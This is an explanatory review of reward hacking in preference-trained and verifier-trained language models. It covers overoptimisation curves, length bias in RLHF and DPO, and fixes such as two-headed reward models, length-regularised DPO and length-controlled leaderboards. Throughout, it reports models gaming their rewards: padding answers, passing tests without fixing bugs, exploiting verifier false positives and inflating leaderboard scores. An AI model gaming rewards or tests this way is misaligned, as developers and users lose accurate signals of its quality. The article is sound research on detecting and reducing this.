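# How Well Fixes for Reward Hacking Worked in Preference-Trained Models, and What That Predicts for Reasoning Models

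## What is reward hacking, and what would count as fixing it?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training reward in a way its designers did not intend. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a number for each attempt (the reward), and shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers. The reward is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. Chatbot developers, for example, want helpful answers but can't measure helpfulness directly, so they use a prediction of which of two answers a person would pick. A chatbot hacks this reward if it scores higher by padding its answers, and a coding model hacks its reward if it gets the tests to pass without fixing the bug.

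The general worry predates language models and is popularly stated as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How quickly a measure becomes unreliable depends a good deal on its source. Developers of language models have relied mainly on two sources, a score learned from human preferences and a program that checks answers.

### Training on human preferences

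Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a language model that can already continue a text fluently and trains it to raise a score learned from human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a three-step recipe that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as canonical. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then compared answers that models had produced. Finally, OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind of answers that won those comparisons.

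The comparisons supply the human judgement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so some of what looks like preference in such data is just disagreement between people.

To turn pairs into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It gives each answer a hidden strength r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two strengths:

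P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The reward model is a network that learns from the pairs to predict which answer people prefer, and its output serves as the reward. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log P(winner beats loser) over all the pairs. If the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss for that pair is 0.31; if it scores the winner 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. The procedure doesn't record why people chose each answer, so if they tended to pick longer ones, the network can use length to predict their preferences.

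In the last step, the language model in training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers seldom use the bare score. They subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty is about 2.3λ. It is called a KL penalty because the average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

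Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for penalizing the policy's distance from the starting model. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. It only discourages the policy from moving far enough to exploit them, and it discourages real improvements at the same distance just as much.

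There are simpler ways to use the same preferences. Best-of-n selection draws n answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Increasing n optimises the reward more strongly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, with the same trade-off between reward and KL built in.

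### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training a model past the point where further gains in its proxy reward, the score from the reward model, come with a fall in the true quality of its answers. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised model scores higher on new prompts too, but the score measures quality imperfectly.

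Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and with the most, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

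Plotting the whole curve that way would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the truth and called it the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

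It rose and then fell, along two fairly simple curves. With d standing for the square root of KL, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model, they fitted:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gain grows and β how fast it erodes. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment out to n = 60,000, and it still fitted the new data.

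Some numbers make the shape easier to see. Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are round figures for illustration and not fitted values. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n converts n into KL. (Gao and colleagues used it as exact; *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that it is an upper bound.)

| d | KL | Answers drawn (n), roughly | Gain in gold score |
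|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and its height is α²/(4β), which is 1. By d = 4 the gain has fallen back to zero, even though the proxy score has kept rising. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height. The reinforcement-learning curve also has a peak, at d = e^(α/β − 1).

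The table also shows why people can disagree about when reward hacking begins. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term for a policy whose true reward has dropped below that of the policy it started from. By that definition, nothing up to d = 4 counts. A broader definition covers any unintended way of scoring well, including a chatbot padding its answers, even if it's still more useful than before training. The broader definition fits the history of preference training better, because most of the problems there occurred in models that were improving overall.

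Results on single questions are less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score and a gold score below zero. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge, although the gold scores in these experiments also came only from a model.

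Larger proxy reward models improved the peak gold score, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a substantial gain, while training on the same comparisons four times gave none. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL distance. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, acted like stopping the run early. It did not raise the gold score available at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

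They also proposed an explanation for why the curve bends down, which matters for what a fix has to do. If the proxy were simply the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal spread, the gold score would rise about half as much as the proxy, but it would never fall. They thought the most likely cause of a fall was that optimisation pushes answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

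These results come from older models. The policies were GPT-3 models, which the researchers did not expect to be capable of manipulating a reward model on purpose. They said the curves might break down once models could. The set-up also did not capture the gap between what labellers click and what people actually want.

Later work has found the same rising-and-falling shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The 2022 experiments had lacked a clean rule for the effect of data, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so once K passes about log M, more optimisation can only exploit the proxy's errors. They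 tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but without human labels or actual policy training. The rule fitted well, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M did about equally well. It implies that more data is a limited remedy, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

### Rewards from a checker

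If the learned score is the problem, one option is to train without it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published recipe for training chat models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this approach. It kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a verifier, which is a program or model that checks an answer and returns the reward. For school mathematics problems, the verifier extracted the final number from the policy's answer and gave 10 points if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. For code, a verifier can run tests.

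RLVR became the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. It appealed early on partly because it looked hard to cheat. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cited reward hacking as the reason for using no neural reward models in its reasoning training. The reward for a reasoning problem had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the working inside the right tags.

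A reward model estimates how people would judge an answer, while a verifier applies a fixed rule. The reward model's scores are slightly wrong for most answers, and the optimiser drifts towards the answers it scores too highly. A verifier's rule is correct for many problems, but when it accepts a wrong or dishonest answer, called a false positive, that answer earns the full reward every time. Reasoning models have found ways to produce false positives. A person can often read a faulty verifier and fix it, but nobody can do the same for a reward model's preference for long answers, which is spread across billions of weights.

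*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, notes that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and that the main difficulty shifts from estimating what people want to finding the rare answers that earn any reward. Overoptimisation also still occurred with these rewards. When the *Tulu 3* researchers weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score over a broad set of evaluations usually dropped.

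### Four tests of a fix

A perfect fix would be a reward that never led to hacking, however hard a model was optimised against it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives a model nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for narrower sets of policies. But a language model can write almost anything, so it seems safer to assume that some hacking will stay possible and to use four tests to judge how much a fix achieved.

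1. The symptom falls. Answers get shorter, or fewer solutions tamper with the tests. This is the easiest to measure.
2. Quality holds, as judged by something other than the reward used in training. Cutting every answer off at 50 words would cure long-windedness and ruin the chatbot.
3. The gain survives stronger optimisation: a larger n, a longer run, a weaker KL penalty. A fix that moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 has bought room, which is worth having, but the fall still comes. In the DPO experiments, a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate without relieving overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.
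4. No other exploit takes its place. This is the hardest to check, since it means looking for faults that nobody has listed yet.

A hypothetical example shows how a fix can pass the first test and fail the fourth. A travel company's chatbot has learned to write 400-word replies because its reward model gives long replies high scores. The developers subtract points for length and train again, and the average reply drops to 180 words. But the reward model also gives higher scores to replies that sound precise. Now that longer replies no longer raise its score, the policy raises it by quoting opening hours and ticket prices, many of them made up. The share of replies with a false detail rises from 5% to 30%. Raters who don't check these details think the new replies are as good as the old ones, so the fix also passes a careless version of the quality test.

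## How much of the early gain from preference training was only longer answers?

By 2023 researchers knew that RLHF tended to make models write longer answers, but most papers mentioned this in passing and treated the gain in quality as the real result. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study they revised in 2024, asked how much of that gain came from the extra length. They ran ordinary RLHF on three sets of preference data, all concerned with helpfulness:

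- WebGPT: 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack: 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- RLCD: 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, all written by a language model. Prompts told the model to be helpful for one reply and unhelpful for the other, so no person compared them.

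The researchers started with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, which had already learned to imitate example answers. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. Its average answer grew on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

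One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model answered with one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model also mentioned discomfort, injury risk, personal choice, and medical conditions and their treatments, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

### Separating length from the rest of the reward

A policy can raise its average reward by writing better answers of the same length or by writing longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each band. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers, to get the non-length reward gain.

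Suppose a policy writes 100 answers before training and 100 after, and they all fall into two bands:

| Band | Before training | After training | Gain within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 80 answers, average reward 0.0 | 20 answers, average reward 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200–219 tokens | 20 answers, average reward 1.0 | 80 answers, average reward 1.1 | 0.1 |

The average reward rose from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70. Within each length band, it rose by only 0.10, so about 14% of the gain did not come from length. The rest came from the model writing more answers in the long band, where the reward model already gave higher scores.

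In the experiments, the share of the gain that did not come from length was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already long and the researchers capped them at 256 tokens, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more. Singhal and colleagues also thought technical questions called for more than length.

A weakness of the measure is that it counts any improvement that takes extra words as an effect of length. If a policy learns to include a missing step in a recipe, the answer moves into a longer band and the gain counts as length. So the 2% for WebGPT doesn't mean the other 98% was padding.

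### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on answer length. They judged the results with a panel of 12 simulated annotators, which were OpenAI models prompted to choose between two answers. On WebGPT, the panel preferred the length-only policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

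Each comparison used 500 prompts, so gaps of one or two points are well within sampling error. As far as this panel could tell, a reward model trained on thousands of human comparisons was hardly better than counting tokens.

This is more worrying than the result from the bands because it concerns how good the answers seemed to a separate panel, not just how the reward model scored them. But it doesn't show whether the longer answers were really better or the panel shared the reward models' bias toward length.

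### The first fixes

The researchers first tried four changes to PPO, leaving the reward models as they were.

The simplest fix was a stronger KL penalty, which in theory would keep answers closer to their original length by keeping the policy closer to the starting model. The researchers tripled the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12; larger values interfered with training.

They also tried adding a length penalty, σ(1 − length/N), to the reward, where N is a target length and σ is a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. With N = 100, the reward for a 100-token answer doesn't change, while a 200-token answer loses one standard deviation. The targets were close to the starting model's average lengths.

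Another change replaced every answer more than 24 tokens over the target with a random answer from the same batch, so the policy never learned from the long ones. The last was reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from each reward and divides the result by the running standard deviation. Other researchers had used it to stabilize training, and its formula has no length term.

Three further changes altered the preference data and trained a new reward model on the result:

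- Balancing removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length.
- Augmentation added 25% more pairs, in which the losing answer to the right question beat a winning answer to some other question. This teaches the reward model to check that an answer is relevant.
- Truncation kept about half of the pairs, leaving out those on which an earlier reward model had been confident.

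Each cell in the table gives the average length in tokens, the average reward, and how often the panel preferred the answers over those from ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO scores 50% by definition. The last three rows omit the reward because scores from new reward models are on different scales.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 / −0.45 / 42% | 203 / 0.05 / 42% | 59 / 4.4 / 37% |
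| Ordinary PPO | 230 / 0.25 / 50% | 257 / 0.74 / 50% | 94 / 5.5 / 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 / −0.06 / 45% | 250 / 0.30 / 45% | 97 / 5.2 / 43% |
| Length penalty | failed to converge | failed to converge | 72 / 5.2 / 44% |
| Dropping long answers | 127 / −0.13 / 48% | failed to converge | failed to converge |
| Reward scaling | 128 / −0.05 / 49% | 249 / 0.40 / 46% | 82 / 5.0 / 41% |
| Balanced data | no result given | 148 / – / 57% | 82 / – / 44% |
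| Augmented data | 139 / – / 49% | 256 / – / 58% | 112 / – / 44% |
| Truncated data | 141 / – / 44% | 244 / – / 44% | 97 / – / 50% |

Every run that changed only PPO still produced longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than ordinary PPO. The length penalty, the most direct fix, converged on only one of three datasets. In the failed runs, the reward didn't rise during training, and stricter versions of the penalty tended to make this worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that a length penalty that did converge shortened answers as intended but made the policy overconfident.

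WebGPT gave the most encouraging results among these runs. Reward scaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the panel liked the shorter answers about as much (49%). Dropping long answers did nearly as well. The extra hundred or so tokens in an ordinary WebGPT answer seem to have raised the reward while adding almost nothing the panel valued.

The fixes worked less well on RLCD. With the stronger KL penalty, answers were slightly longer than with ordinary PPO, and the panel liked them less. The length penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the preference rate fell to 44%.

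### Why balancing worked on Stack and not on RLCD

The best result in the table comes from balancing the Stack data. Answers fell to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and the panel preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time, so the reward model had evidently learned something about quality besides length.

Balancing helped much less on RLCD. The reward model's scores still rose strongly with length, and the policy's answers were longer than the starting model's and preferred less often than ordinary PPO's. More generally, balancing weakened the link between reward and length but also made the reward models worse at predicting preferences.

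A reward model can learn to favour length even from data in which longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. In the original data, always picking the longer answer would match the preference label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. That imbalance is too small to explain how closely the reward model's scores followed length.

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data. For each pair, they subtracted the loser's score from the winner's and averaged the difference over every pass but the first. A large positive average means the model was confidently right, and a large negative one means it was confidently wrong.

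For most pairs, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers stayed close to zero, so the model never really learned to tell them apart. When the model confidently picked the right answer, that answer was nearly always the longer one. Its confident mistakes usually also involved picking the longer answer. The researchers concluded that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is the right one, can dominate what a reward model learns.

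This would explain how a bias survives balancing. Imagine 100 pairs won by the longer answer and 100 won by the shorter. In the first group, 30 pairs compare a full reply with an obvious brush-off, while in the second only five are that easy. Although the groups are the same size, a model that learns mainly from easy pairs will still learn that longer is better.

The accuracy figures also fit this diagnosis. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer only 62% of the time, about six points better than always choosing the longer one. WebGPT was also the dataset where length accounted for the most reward.

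Still, the evidence that easy pairs are the problem is mostly correlational, and the obvious test did not support it. Truncation roughly amounts to leaving out the easy pairs, so it should have helped. On WebGPT, answers got shorter but were preferred less often, and on RLCD they were slightly longer than with ordinary PPO. The RLCD reward model seemed to learn even less without its easy pairs. The easy pairs probably contained useful information as well as the bias.

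Changing the training method or the size of the reward model didn't help much. Policies trained with DPO also wrote longer answers on all three datasets, and on WebGPT answer length rose from 100 tokens to 164. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only marginally more accurate than a smaller one.

The direction of the length bias depended on what the labels were for. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers, with a correlation of about −0.3 between score and length, presumably because refusals are short and safe. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data and again found that scores rose strongly with length.

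### Could the longer answers really have been better?

Singhal and colleagues accepted that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, and in one of their samples the longer answer was also the better one. The models were asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then continued for more than a hundred words, most of which weren't needed to answer the question.

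The panel's own preference for longer answers also matters. The panel came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced simulated annotators as a cheap substitute for human ones. A basic version using GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%). On ordinary answers, the humans chose the longer one 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%.

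The AlpacaEval leaderboard, which grew out of the same project, at first made no correction for length because people had shown similar biases. Those biases proved easy to exploit once developers started competing on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested one GPT-4 model, changing only its instructions. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. A statistical correction for length raised the correlation between the leaderboard's rankings and those from human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction should have lowered that correlation if the judge's preference for longer answers had simply matched people's.

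So the length-only result probably overstates how good those policies were. But a bias towards length can't explain every result in the table. The panel preferred the balanced Stack answers even though they were over 100 tokens shorter, and it rated WebGPT answers of 128 and 230 tokens almost equally. If the panel was biased towards long answers, the shorter ones were, if anything, better than their scores suggest.

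Human judges also tend to pick longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the preferred answers were generally longer in 14 commonly used preference datasets. In multilingual comparisons, *PARIKSHA* (2024) found that both people and models slightly favoured longer answers, and that the preference was a little stronger in people. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found the same pattern outside labelling work, in votes from people using a chat service. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These users also favoured answers that took longer to load, which suggests that some were judging by apparent effort.

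None of this separates useful detail from padding, since naturally longer answers often contain more information. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) made this point about its own finding that GPT-4 preferred longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem by having a language model rewrite answers to be wordier while keeping the content much the same. Preference models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The researchers also collected three human votes on each of 100 such pairs, and the models' choices often conflicted with the human majority. Length was also one of the two features on which chatbots used as judges differed most from people. So at least part of the models' preference for length is a preference for padding that people don't share.

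People's preference for length also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers were told to choose the summary that made better use of its length, and length had no significant effect on their judgements. RLCD's preferred replies were chosen without human judgement, yet they were longer than the rejected ones more often than in either of the other datasets.

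The most direct check is to correct human judgments of RLHF outputs for length. Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts and found that length explained about a third of RLHF's advantage over supervised training in their largest models. After the correction, people still preferred the model's summaries to those written by the original posters about 65% of the time.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, fitted a curve that predicts how often people prefer one answer from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for answers of equal length. For summaries, this correction lowered the RLHF model's win rate over its starting model from 73% to 61%, removing about half of its margin over an even split. For helpful dialogue, the rate fell only from 64% to 61%. On a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, the correction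 left no meaningful improvement.

These figures from human evaluations suggest that RLHF usually improved answers beyond making them longer, though by less than the headline win rates implied, and on some data perhaps not at all. The figures are rough. Lee and colleagues warned that their curve might misrepresent the relationship between length and preference, and correcting for length removes the benefit of useful detail as well as padding.

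That makes it hard to say how much length bias a fix should remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing the bias but leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero. People sometimes ask for long answers, and a reward model that ignored length would misjudge the answers to those requests.

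## Did length control work, and did other surface features take length's place?

The early fixes changed PPO's settings or the preference data, in the hope that this would reduce length bias. From 2024, researchers targeted length in the reward directly, so that a policy would gain nothing from padding its answers. Some redesigned the reward model, some changed DPO's loss, and others corrected the scores afterwards.

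### A reward model with two outputs

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the reward model two final layers, or heads, instead of one. One head outputs a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The researchers trained the sum of the two scores to predict which answer people preferred, then discarded the length head and trained the policy on r_Q alone.

The preference labels don't show how much of a score comes from length, so the loss needs extra terms to separate the two:

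loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) + |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length) + |W_Q · W_L|

Here r is r_Q + r_L, and σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a gap in strength into a probability. The researchers calculated the correlations over a batch of answers, separately for winners and losers. The loss rises if the quality score correlates with length, positively or negatively, and falls if the length score correlates positively with length. W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads, and the last term trains the heads to use different features of the answer. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the extra terms perfectly, so the researchers normalised the weights to prevent this.

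The model was trained on 22,065 human comparisons of chatbot answers. The rank correlation between its scores and answer length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy on new pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the longer answer won 66% of those pairs.

Some length bias remained, though. When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model scored it higher 39.3% of the time and the two-headed one 45.4%, which is still below the 50% expected by chance. One possible reason is that the correlation terms compare answers to different prompts, so they don't necessarily remove a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Another is that longer answers in this dataset often had better content.

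Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average answer length, and compared the best result from each method at each length. From 210 tokens upwards, policies trained on the quality head did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even though training with the ordinary model included length penalties, capped rewards and a larger search over settings. Eight students also compared answers of similar length and preferred those from the quality head at all three lengths tested. The student comparison was small, with 60 prompts per comparison, and the students had been told to value brevity.

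### Length control inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to redesign, and its length problem was at least as bad. In the dialogue data used in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024), preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The DPO policy amplified that four-token difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data.

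Their fix starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a charge c for each token. With λ as the weight on the KL penalty and |y| as the length of answer y, the best policy for the new objective satisfies:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − c·|y|) / λ )

Solving this for r and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives DPO's usual loss with one addition:

loss = −log σ( λ·log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − λ·log(π(l)/π₀(l)) + c·(|w| − |l|) )

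Here w is the winning answer and l is the losing one. When the winner is longer, the policy learns less from the pair, because the bonus makes the loss treat the pair as if the policy had already learned it. The sign is therefore correct, even though it can seem to reward length.

At the start of training, both log ratios are zero. With c = 0.01, one of the values in the experiments, a winner that is 100 tokens longer makes the expression in brackets equal 1. σ is then 0.73, and the pair's gradient gets a weight of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73, which is 2.7 times as large. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5.

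Park and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Average length stayed much closer to the starting model's. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Because GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, roughly unchanged win rates were a decent result.

A stronger KL penalty could also shorten answers, but at matched lengths the length-regularised policies had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later reduced how much length affects the likelihoods in DPO's loss, and obtained answers 10–40% shorter with better performance.

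### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected the reward model's scores without changing the model. They assumed that each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on the answer's length. They estimated the bias by averaging the scores of many answers of about the same length.

Suppose a reward model gives these scores, and we also know the average score for answers of each length:

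| | Length in characters | Score | Average score at that length | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1,200 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 500 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A's raw score is 0.5 higher than B's. But A is longer, and the difference in length alone would predict a lead of 0.8. The corrected gap is therefore 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so B wins.

The fuller version replaces the simple averages with a locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives more weight to answers of similar length, so it can follow a curved relationship between length and score. It needs no new training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

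Across 33 reward models, a correction for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, because the models use different reward scales and the same penalty left some of them favouring short answers. The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by about three points on average, although a few models lost up to about a point.

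The researchers then used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. In one run with Llama-3-8B, answers averaged 1,967 characters before DPO, 2,404 after DPO with the original scores, and 1,867 with the corrected ones. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 42% with the original scores and 51% with the corrected ones. The fixed penalty on length did nearly as well in this run, with an average of 1,989 characters and a 50% win rate, so the more complex correction may add little once someone has found a suitable penalty.

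The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. Where longer answers are better, it removes reward they deserve. Huang and colleagues added a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, but someone still has to choose how much to subtract.

### Fitting a curve to length

A fixed penalty per token assumes each extra token raises the reward by the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* tested this by training a small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped. A fixed penalty would therefore be too low for short answers or too high for long ones.

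Every eight steps, the method switches between training the small network to predict the reward and training the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The reward model also keeps learning from the preference pairs. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns show how often each reward model's choices matched people's, and the last two describe policies trained on those choices with DPO.

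| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Policy's average answer in tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the comparison is a useful outside check on ODIN, which shortened answers by only 10 tokens on the first base model. On a second, it shortened them by 53 tokens, from 267 to 214.

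Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used automated editing to change an answer's length without changing its content, or the reverse. They did not fit any relationship between length and reward. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is cut to B's length with its content intact, its first choice probably depended on length. When more than half of such edits reversed the choice, they added training pairs in which B beat the shortened A.

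They report less length bias and policies that produce more concise responses. But the new labels are right only if the edits preserve the meaning and the reward model judges well when responses are equally long.

### Correcting the scoreboards

Length control in training doesn't help a developer much if a leaderboard still ranks wordier models higher. The correction to AlpacaEval uses a regression to predict how often a model's answer beats the baseline's:

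P(model wins) = σ( model + φ·tanh(length gap / standard deviation) + instruction )

The model term reflects overall strength, and the instruction term allows for some prompts being harder for a given model. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length gap to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what it would have been with answers of equal length.

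Length control made the score much harder to change by prompting. The GPT-4 model's win rate, which had varied by about 41 points between concise and detailed answers, now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Averaged over several models, the relative spread across such prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. The improvement in agreement with human rankings was less certain, since it was measured on 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07.

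In the new ranking, an older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places, while several open models trained with RLHF fell. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with open models having exploited the leaderboard's length bias.

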